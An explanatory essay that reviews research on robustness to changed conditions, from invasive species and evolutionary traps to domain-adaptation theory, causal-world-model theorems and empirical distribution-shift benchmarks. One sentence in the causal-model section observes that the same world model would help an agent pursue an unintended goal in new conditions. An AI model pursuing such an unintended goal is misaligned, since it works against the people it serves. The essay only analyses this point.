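In *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments*, Morris (2014) finds that most research shows only that plasticity is useful in a new place, not that the population would have died out without it. An ideal study, he argues, would show that the plasticity existed before the change, that it happened to be beneficial afterwards, and that because of it individuals survived and the population lasted for generations.

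Morris describes an experiment on water fleas that comes closer than most to testing this. Engel and Tollrian raised an invasive species, which changes its body shape in response to predators, alongside a native one that does not. The invader won when there were predators and the native species won when there were none, so plasticity was an advantage only under the threat it suited.

Broader comparisons have given conflicting answers. In 2011 Davidson, Jennions and Nicotra combined results from 75 pairs of invasive and non-invasive plants and found that the invasive ones were more plastic, though the extra plasticity only sometimes went with better growth or reproduction. That year Palacio-López and Gianoli combined a different set of plant comparisons and found no overall difference in plasticity. Morris thinks the meta-analyses he reviewed support a role for plasticity, but he warns that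 researchers usually grow the plants in isolation and in contrived conditions. Plasticity in plants, such as growing larger leaves in shade, also differs from the kind a bird shows when it learns to open a new kind of nut.

The answer can also depend on which species researchers compare. *How ecological and evolutionary theory expanded the 'ideal weed' concept* (Lau and Funk, 2023) describes a study of annual plants in Germany in which invasive species were stronger competitors than natives only when the researchers compared common invaders with rare natives. Their advantage may have come from being common rather than from being invasive. A trait can also help at one stage of an invasion and hinder at another. For instance, small seeds are more likely to reach a new site, but large seeds give seedlings more stored food.

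Learning experiments on animals are few and mixed. The review *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* (Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting, 2020) reports that invasive green crabs improved more over five days in how fast they found buried mussels than native blue crabs did. However, European fruit flies that had colonised Chile were no better than flies from Europe at learning where to lay their eggs, though they laid more of them. A species can succeed in a new place by reproducing quickly, even if its members are no better at dealing with conditions there.

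### When a good cue turns bad

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to good choices leads them to bad ones after the environment changes. The cue has become a spurious feature, though it may have been reliable for thousands of generations.

African penguins are in such a trap off south-western Africa. In 2017 Sherley and colleagues published satellite tracks of young penguins from eight breeding sites. The birds travelled long distances and found water with a surface temperature of 14.5 to 17.5 °C and a high concentration of chlorophyll, about 11 milligrams per cubic metre. Cold water full of plankton used to be a reliable sign of fish. Fishing and climate change have since depleted the fish in some of these areas, but the water there is still cold and rich in chlorophyll. Sherley and colleagues used a population model to estimate that breeding numbers were about 50% lower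 than if the young birds had fed in unaffected waters.

Learning can free an animal from a trap, but only if it gets usable feedback in time. A young penguin that reaches waters with little food may starve before it can try elsewhere. Other animals can learn about a danger without experiencing it themselves. Szabo and colleagues describe experiments in which crayfish smelled goldfish, which they do not recognise as predators, together with chemicals from a crushed crayfish. The crayfish then avoided the smell of goldfish alone. After a day's exposure, one invasive species still avoided the smell three weeks later, while its native Italian competitor had stopped after two weeks. The goldfish posed no danger, so the crayfish had learned a false alarm. That is usually less harmful than ignoring a real predator, but the same process could keep an animal away from harmless things that it needs.

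### Plastic responses in the wrong direction

A plastic response can be maladaptive, moving an organism further from what would suit its new conditions. This is a particular risk when past selection could not have shaped the response.

In a study published in 2015, Ghalambor and colleagues moved guppies in Trinidad from a stream with predatory cichlids to streams without them. Three to four generations later, they compared gene activity in the brains of the descendants with that of the original population. The activity of 135 gene transcripts had evolved in the same direction in the separate transplanted populations. It had also moved towards that of guppies native to a cichlid-free stream, which suggests that the changes were adaptive. The team also raised fish from the original population without predators to see how their gene activity responded before any evolution. For 89% of the 135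 transcripts, this immediate response was opposite to the change that later evolved.

The method somewhat exaggerates this figure. The immediate response is a gene's activity in original fish raised without predators (A) minus its activity in original fish raised with them (B). The evolved change is its activity in transplanted fish (C) minus A. A measurement error that makes A too high raises A − B and lowers C − A, so even if the two changes are unrelated, we should expect them to have opposite signs in more than 50% of genes. Gene activity in the brain is also only an indirect measure of behaviour. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a plastic response to new conditions will be helpful.

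The transplanted populations still survived and adapted. Ghalambor and colleagues suggest that the poor initial responses, though bad for individual fish, sped up the population's evolution, because selection is stronger when the fish's traits are further from those that suit the new environment.

### Evolution and unknown unknowns

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers can learn from how evolution handles Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the possible outcomes can be assigned probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk at the roulette table. The invention of the wheel is an example of uncertainty, because nobody could have estimated its probability beforehand without already having the idea of a wheel. Lehman and colleagues define robustness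 to this kind of uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in novel situations that nobody could foresee.

Lehman and colleagues describe the usual approach in machine learning as anticipate-and-train. Developers collect problems, add others they can imagine, train one system on all of them and release it into a world that keeps changing. Lehman and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the rewards. Researchers normally assume that the same process holds in training and in use, so the model gives the system no incentive to prepare for a state outside the set.

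They argue that hard optimisation can even make a system more fragile. For example, an aircraft gains slightly by carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination, as long as every flight goes to plan, so a system trained on such flights would learn to carry no reserve. They also don't expect generalisation to solve the problem. In one of their examples, an agent has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness, and finds a new kind whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A network would probably classify it as edible, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone, because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

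Lehman and colleagues call evolution's approach diversify-and-filter. Each lineage is in effect a bet on how to survive, and they give four reasons why the surviving lineages are robust. Lineages have to persist through whatever happens over very long periods. New variants keep appearing. Each species' adaptations create new problems for other species, as tall trees did for browsing animals. And evolution can alter any part of an organism, including the way it learns. Their example is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast water in the late 1980s, spread rapidly and displaced native species. They contrast it with a self-driving system trained only on American roads, which they can hardly imagine working in Britain without further training.

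*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adopts the argument and treats optimisation and the open-ended search for novelty as both necessary for adaptation. It offers no new test of whether searching for novelty produces robust individuals.

### Survivors and individuals

The zebra mussel is weak evidence because people noticed it only after it had succeeded. Szabo and colleagues stress that an invasion has several stages, and a species that fails at any of them never becomes invasive. Suppose ships carried 1,000 species into the lakes and each had a 1% chance of settling there. About ten would succeed, and each would look robust, even though we assumed they were no more robust than the other 990. Records of deliberate introductions are better evidence because they include failures. But people chose which species to release, and the number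 of animals released strongly affects success, which suggests that many introductions failed because too few animals were released rather than because the species was unsuited to the new environment.

The native species that the mussel displaced were also products of a long process of diversifying and filtering, and the mussel's arrival was new to them. A lineage's long survival is evidence that it can withstand the kinds of shock it has already been through, but says much less about other kinds. Many successful invaders may also have faced conditions not very different from those they evolved in. Wang and Liu found that birds established themselves more easily where conditions were closer to those of their native range, and European and American lakes have a lot in common.

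A robust lineage may consist of very unreliable individuals. Suppose a female mussel lays a million eggs in her life and the population doubles every generation. Two parents then leave four surviving offspring, and the other 999,996 die. Invasion biologists would usually count this as a success.

Evolution can work this way because it is a domain-general learner. Variation and selection operate the same way on wings, livers and fears. Tooby and Cosmides expected a content-free animal to die before it learned how to live. Something like that does happen to most variants in a population, but the lineage survives because others replace them. People who use a machine will seldom accept reliability that depends on so many failures. If a thousand different driving systems went onto the roads and crashes removed the bad ones, the survivors might be very good, but the public would have suffered the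 crashes. Developers can instead select systems in simulation, as open-ended training does by continually generating new tasks, but the simulation may leave out conditions that matter later.

*Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links the spread of birds into cities both to larger brains and to differences between individuals in how much they fear people. If a species has both bold and timid members, a few will probably suit a city from the start. That lets the species establish itself there, though the timid birds may do no better than they would in a species where every bird was timid.

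Lehman and colleagues have better evidence in cases where individuals cope. An American driving in Britain for the first time usually manages, despite some alarm. The example partly reflects continued learning and knowledge passed on by others, since the driver can read the signs, has heard that the British drive on the left, and keeps learning at every junction. Their other examples involve inborn responses. Mice fear open spaces in general, and mammals respond to possible danger quickly and with many false alarms, because a needless flight does far less harm than a missed predator. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. This rule is task-specific, but it is broad enough that it can protect a toad from a large, moving predator that no toad has met before.

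## What can be proved about a learner when conditions change?

The toad's rule helps only against new predators that resemble the old ones. Mathematicians have studied this kind of dependence in learners generally, and have proved that no learner's average performance on unseen cases, taken over every possible problem, is better than chance. They have also found an upper limit on a learner's error after conditions change, and worked out what an agent must know to cope with a wide range of changes.

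### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. It covers all possible problems with yes-or-no answers, counting each equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy across these problems on examples it has not seen.

Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch is either up or down, so there are eight possible settings, and a learner has seen what the lamp does at seven of them. In those seven, the lamp was on whenever the first switch was up and off whenever it was down. The learner now has to predict what the lamp does at the eighth setting, with all three switches up.

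A rule for the lamp gives "on" or "off" for each of the eight settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Only two fit the seven observations. In one, the lamp always follows the first switch, and in the other it does so except when all three switches are up. If all 256 rules are equally likely, so are these two, and the learner has an even chance of being right whatever it predicts. The same is true for any other seven observations, so averaged over all 256 rules, a learner that looks for patterns does no better on the eighth setting than one that always answers "off".

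Under such theorems, a specially designed learner averages 50% over all possible problems, just as any other learner does. It does better only on problems that suit its assumptions, and the theorems don't establish how common those problems are. They therefore don't show that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner, though people often cite them for that claim, which would support the evolutionary psychologists' case.

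### A general preference for simple rules

Most people would expect the lamp to be on at the eighth setting, because a rule without an exception is simpler. Goldblum and colleagues argue that preferring simpler rules works in many domains because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the list of results.

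Drawing a problem uniformly is the same as tossing a coin for every answer. The chance that a program can shorten the resulting string by k binary digits or more is at most 2^(1−k). For 20 digits, that is less than one in 500,000. Real answers are much easier to compress. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the answers in several tables of data and two standard collections of labelled pictures, and in most cases they saved a great deal of space, even after counting the network itself.

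Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so a convolutional network's assumptions about images did not help. The network still predicted well, and its bias towards simple rules accounted for almost all of this success. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Language models with random weights already favoured repetitive sequences, so this bias does not come only from training.

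This is good evidence that one general inductive bias can serve many domains. It is weaker evidence about changed conditions, because the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. A preference for simplicity could even do harm after a shift. "Green background means cow" is probably a simpler rule than any description of a cow's shape, so a learner that favors simple rules may be especially quick to learn the spurious feature.

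Guarantees can be very strong as long as the data distribution stays the same. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that an engineer could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, and with a probability above 99%, the winner's error on fresh data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. The calculation does not apply if the fresh data come from a different distribution.

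Zhao proves that without further assumptions nothing can replace it. Suppose some kinds of input never occur in training but make up 40% of cases in use. There could be two worlds with identical training examples but opposite correct answers for all the new inputs. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same rule in both, and each answer it gives to a new input is wrong in one of them. Its overall error is therefore at least 20% in at least one world.

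### A limit on the error in new conditions

To guarantee anything, one has to assume some connection between the old conditions and the new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed how such a connection limits the error. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then serves a new user. The filter is a rule h that the learner has picked from a set H of available rules. Its error for the new user, ε_T(h), obeys

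ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the proportion of emails that the filter gets wrong on the training distribution.

Any two rules in H disagree on some proportion of the training emails and some proportion of the new user's emails. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two proportions across all pairs of rules.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error of any single rule in H, where total error is the rule's error in training plus its error for the new user.

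Suppose the filter gets 5% of training emails wrong. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most disagree on 10% of training emails and 25% of the new user's, so the distance d is 0.3 and half of it is 0.15. The best shared rule misclassifies 1% of the training emails and 1% of the new user's, which makes λ 0.02. The limit is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22, so the filter will misjudge at most 22% of the new user's emails.

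The proof can be followed with the same numbers. On training emails, the filter and the best shared rule can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of emails. For the new user, that rate can be at most 15 percentage points higher, or 21%. The filter can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best shared rule or where that rule is wrong, so its error is at most 21% + 1% = 22%.

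Engineers can estimate the distance without knowing which of the new emails are spam. Roughly, they train a classifier to tell old emails from new ones, and the distance is small if it cannot. But an estimate from a limited sample needs a margin for error, which can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using rules based on 1,600 words and phrases and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the margin in their theorem is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. They used a rough estimate of the distance instead, and found that classifiers trained on types of product more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews.

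### Why the last term needs labelled data

No amount of unlabelled data reveals λ, because λ depends on the right answers in the new conditions. Suppose a tax office has a rule that correctly identifies the returns on which tax is owed. The next year's returns look just like the old ones, so d is 0. If the law has not changed, the old rule is right in both years and λ is 0. But if a lower tax threshold has changed the right answer for 30% of returns, any single rule must be wrong about each of those returns in one year or the other, and λ is 0.3. The unlabelled returns are identical in the two cases, so they can't show which value is correct.

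According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating this term usually takes at least some labelled data from the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier. In a calculation with values close to those of the reviews, they found that with about 3,130 or more labelled examples from the new conditions, it was best to ignore the old data, however much there was.

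For the reviews, they treated λ as negligible, reasoning that a rule based on words of praise and complaint should work for any product. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what stays the same. Zhao describes a more recent approach in which a learner tests unlabelled data from the new conditions and may refuse to produce a rule. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but not the change in the tax law.

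### Why a high limit does not predict failure

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far below it, as the invented cow and camel pictures from earlier show. Suppose a learner can choose only between classifying by background and classifying by shape. These rules disagree on 14% of the training pictures and on 86% once the backgrounds are swapped. The difference, 0.72, is half the distance in the theorem. Shape is the best shared rule, with an error of 0.10 in each set of conditions, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 0.20.

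| Rule | Error in training | Half the distance | λ | Limit | Actual error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.10 |

The limit is almost exact for the background rule but useless for the shape rule, which loses no accuracy. The distance is the same for both because it depends on the whole set of available rules, not on the one the learner chose. A low limit is reassuring if its terms are known, but an engineer can't tell from a high limit whether a particular system will fail.

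### What an agent must know to cope with many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concluded that an agent that copes with a wide range of shifts must have a causal model. Such a model represents what affects what, so it predicts the results of interventions as well as correlations. For example, a low barometer reading often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

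In this setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision. It then receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A shift can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it.

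Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions yield an approximate model. This model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With probability q someone has turned on an unreliable switch, and otherwise someone has unplugged the lamp. If the lamp lights 80% of the time when the switch is on, the chance that it is lit is 0.8q. The best bet is "lit" when 0.8q is more than 0.5, so when q is above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at 0.625 can calculate that the switch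 lights the lamp with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. Similar tests with the switch off would show whether the switch makes any difference.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system that could match the doctor across all such changes would need much the same knowledge.

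### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires low regret under all mixtures of interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables the agent cannot observe. Probably no real agent meets this condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, though less. In practice the theorem may be more useful in reverse. An agent that lacks a good causal model must do badly under some of these shifts, but the theorem does not identify which.

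The result also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent with one action that is always best would not need to know anything. It holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes some finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision. The assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred matters less, because coping with unknown shifts is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

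The original proof also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This assumption suits a system that labels X-rays but not a robot that moves objects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this assumption and gave a method for extracting causal knowledge from such agents.

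A related theorem deals with new goals instead of new conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in an environment whose workings do not change. They suppose that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

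√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201, so agents that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate models. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the largest possible error at n = 51 is 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that a rare event is possible, and such an event may be what matters after a shift. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to agents that are good only at achieving immediate goals, whose choices need not reveal any such model.

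*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) takes the opposite direction, starting from an agent that already has a causal model. The agent does not know which shift has occurred, so it tracks the probability of each shift along with the state of the world. The paper proves that an established family of planning methods still applies.

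None of these theorems shows that an agent has the right goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. The same model would therefore help an agent pursue an unintended goal in new conditions just as effectively as the intended one.

### What stays the same, and how a learner could know

Each positive result depends on something staying the same when conditions change. A preference for simple rules helps if the simple rule that fitted the old cases also fits the new ones. The limit on error proved by Ben-David and colleagues is low only if one rule works well in both sets of conditions. In the causal theorem, an intervention changes some variables but not how the others work. If every causal relationship in the environment changed at once, knowing the old ones would not help.

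The theorems do not settle whether a system needs to have such knowledge from the start. Richens and Everitt write of agents that "learn" causal models, but their proof uses only the agent's decisions. An animal born with the right model would also satisfy the theorem. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would too, because a model that can be inferred from an agent's decisions need not be a separate part of the agent.

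A learner can get causal knowledge from experience only if that experience contains the right evidence. Suppose it has a long list of barometer readings, each marked "storm" or "no storm", with nothing to show whether the reading or the weather changed first. The list is equally consistent with storms affecting barometers and barometers affecting storms, so more entries of the same kind would not help. Richens and Everitt show that a similar problem arises in ordinary classification. A learner that must cope with changes in both its inputs and the frequency of each answer has to know whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs, and in general it cannot learn this from training examples alone. It needs either a further assumption or data from changed conditions. Even unlabelled data can help, because if a change in how often a disease occurs also changes how often a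 symptom occurs, that is evidence that the disease affects the symptom.

There is some evidence that general learning can produce knowledge of this kind. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered position, even for positions outside the training distribution. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, so this is only weak evidence about messier environments.

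Training on data from several environments can show which relationships are stable across them, and methods such as invariant risk minimisation try to use these relationships. Extending the pattern to a new environment still requires an assumption. If a sign on a scan predicts disease equally well in ten hospitals, there is good reason to expect it to work in an eleventh, provided that the eleventh differs from the ten only in the ways they differ from one another. If all ten use the same make of scanner and the eleventh uses a different one, the data cannot show whether the sign depends on the scanner.

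## How much accuracy do trained models lose when their inputs change?

Engineers can test a model on scans from a different make of scanner and count the mistakes, even when nobody can prove that it will work with that machine. Researchers have run such tests on thousands of models that classify or predict. Some models lost almost no accuracy, while others ended up close to guessing. The loss depends heavily on what has changed, and for many recent models it is hard to tell whether the test conditions were new to them.

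### How researchers build a shift test

A shift test compares a model's accuracy on a random sample of the original data, held out from training, with its accuracy on examples from changed conditions. The difference measures the effect of unfamiliarity only if the two sets are otherwise equally hard, which is difficult to arrange.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten tests from real applications. It treats the data as a mixture of sources, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, which it calls "domains" in a narrower sense than the one used here. A shift changes the share of the data that each source supplies, but not the distribution of data within a source. Some of the tests measure average accuracy on sources that were absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. Others measure accuracy on the worst of the sources that were in training,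 perhaps in small numbers. For example, a model that identified land use from satellite pictures was right for 55.3% of pictures from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, although it had trained on both.

Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that caused a large loss of accuracy, so these tests do not show how much accuracy models lose under a typical shift. They left out several shifts that did not cause a large loss, including a change of location for systems that recognise objects on the road. They also preferred natural shifts to artificial ones, such as adding noise to a picture, because a model that stays accurate under artificial changes may still fail on natural ones.

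### An attempt to copy ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. By 2019 they had tuned their models against the same test pictures for almost ten years, so the high scores might have applied only to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions.

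Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, since it shifts accuracy on 10,000 pictures by only about one point either way. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old pictures had caused the drop. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

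Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder than the originals. When they built a test from only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. The models dated from 2018 or earlier, and later ones score higher on both tests. Still, a slight shift that the researchers had tried hard to avoid lowered accuracy, by one measure, by as much as the field had gained in about five years.

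### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the earlier example of cows and camels, a few animals stood on the wrong background, and a learner had to rely on the background to minimise its training error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another kind of failure, in which the training data do not determine which features the learner relies on.

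Suppose instead that all 500 cows stand on grass, all 500 camels stand on sand, and every animal is easy to see. The background and the animal's shape then each suffice to classify every training picture correctly, and they work equally well on pictures set aside at random for testing. A network could learn to use either, and which one it learns may depend on something as trivial as the random numbers it starts from. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models with about the same score on the ordinary test.

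To look for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting numbers. They then ran three kinds of stress test. One compares accuracy across subgroups, such as patients of different ages. Another measures accuracy on shifted data. The third alters one feature of an example and checks whether the answer changes when it should not. Models that did equally well on the ordinary test performed differently on stress tests in all four areas they studied: computer vision, medical imaging, language, and prediction from health records.

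Whether copies of a model diverge when their inputs change helps to identify why they lose accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Since the ink predicted the label, every copy would probably use it, and only different data or a different training method would help. If the copies diverge, some have learned something better, and a stress test can identify them. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that choosing those copies need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test.

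However, a stress test can only help select models that handle the shifts it includes. The approach also requires training the same model several times. Developers of the largest models can seldom afford that, so outsiders usually can't tell how differently the model would have behaved if it had been trained again.

### Accuracy on the line

Under many shifts, though, models are surprisingly predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones. They also stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is a bigger achievement. (Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely reduces them.)

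The points fell close to a straight line on many pairs of datasets. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy among 219 models tested on the new ImageNet pictures, and 98.4% among 162 satellite image models. Larger networks, longer training and more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. Limits on error like the one Ben-David and colleagues proved would have allowed much more scatter.

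Engineers who know the line can predict a model's accuracy after a shift from its ordinary score, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a similar pattern to make predictions without labelled data. But a close fit does not mean a small loss. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on their new ImageNet test was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so a model that scored 75% on the old test could expect only about 63% on the new one.

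In some important cases, a model's accuracy on familiar inputs is almost no guide to its accuracy on changed ones. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The range remained wide when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

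Models that score higher than others in familiar conditions can score lower than them in new ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this can happen when some training examples are wrongly labelled and the data contain many irrelevant features. A flexible model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to those features, which may do little harm until the features change.

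### CLIP and effective robustness

A model can do better than others in new conditions simply because it is better in all conditions. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy in new conditions exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score in ordinary conditions.

In 2021 CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, became the best-known example. Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. It could then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet's labels. On the old ImageNet test it scored 76.2%, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. For that score, the formula above predicts 64.4% on the new test. ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and CLIP scored 70.1%, so CLIP's effective robustness is nearly 6 points. On sketches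 of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested which of CLIP's differences from earlier models made it more robust. They considered the amount of data, the use of text and the training objective, among other factors, and found that the diversity of the training images explained most of the gain. Training on ImageNet's own images with captions, for instance, did not make a model much more robust.

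ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, while CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which include many drawings. Sketches were therefore out of distribution for ResNet-101 but probably not for CLIP, so the sketch test did not measure the same thing for both models. In other experiments, more varied training data did not always help. Miller and colleagues found that camera-trap models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data than models trained only on camera-trap pictures. Training first on ImageNet did not change the line for satellite models or make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict.

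### Which changes do the most damage?

To find out which changes matter, researchers need to know what data a model was trained on. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore generated their own data. They tested models that forecast simulated physical systems, such as waves and reacting chemicals. Each of the five model designs had one version trained from scratch and three versions, of different sizes, that had already been trained on other simulations. Each model received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

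Chu and colleagues varied how much the system changed from one frame to the next and how complex its starting pattern was. Each had five levels, three within the training range and one beyond each end, for 25 conditions in total. The models trained on only three of these, which paired small changes with simple patterns, medium changes with moderately complex patterns, and large changes with complex patterns. The table gives the average size of the error relative to the size of the true values. A forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

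| Test conditions | Average error |
|---|---|
| The three conditions used in training | 0.225 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.282 |
| Starting pattern outside the training range | 0.287 |
| Change between frames outside the training range | 0.428 |
| Both outside the training range | 0.419 |

A model could be fairly reliable with unfamiliar starting patterns but poor with unfamiliar speeds. Some new conditions were easier than those in training, often because the starting pattern was simpler.

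The reported loss also depends on which average is used. When Chu and colleagues divided each model's error at unfamiliar speeds by its error in training conditions, the mean ratio was 4.75 and the median was 1.9. Error grew about ninefold in a few systems, such as waves, which raised the mean. A ratio can also be large because the original error was tiny, so the forecast may still be useful.

Losses were larger for detectors of AI-written text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language network, on one collection of human and machine texts at a time and tested it on the others. The IntelLabs collection contains reviews of scientific papers, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several kinds of text. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught when its threshold was set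 to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. A detector that flagged texts at random would also catch 1%.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

A detector that identified machine-written reviews almost perfectly was nearly useless on MAGE. But the detector trained on MIRAGE did better on reviews than on MIRAGE itself, and the one trained on MAGE caught about 90% of the machine-written texts in HC3, an older set of ChatGPT answers. Reviews and early ChatGPT answers may be easier to recognise. A score after a shift therefore depends on how difficult the new examples are as well as how unfamiliar they are.

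These figures also make the detectors look safer than they would be in use, because finding a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts requires human texts of the new kind. Shen and colleagues tested detectors without that correction, training them on nine of MAGE's ten subject areas and testing them on the tenth. Of 5,000 human-written texts from unfamiliar areas, the detectors gave 3,019 (60.4%) a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written.

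### Does scale remove the problem?

CLIP's success supports two different claims. One is that models become robust to change as they and their training data grow. The other is that scale mainly widens the range of situations covered in training, so models encounter new conditions less often but still fail when they do.

Models that are more accurate in familiar conditions usually lose less accuracy in new ones. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The oldest method they tried lost 12.5 points on the new pictures, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, however, the loss shrank much less, from 12.5 points for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, to 10.7 for the best model.

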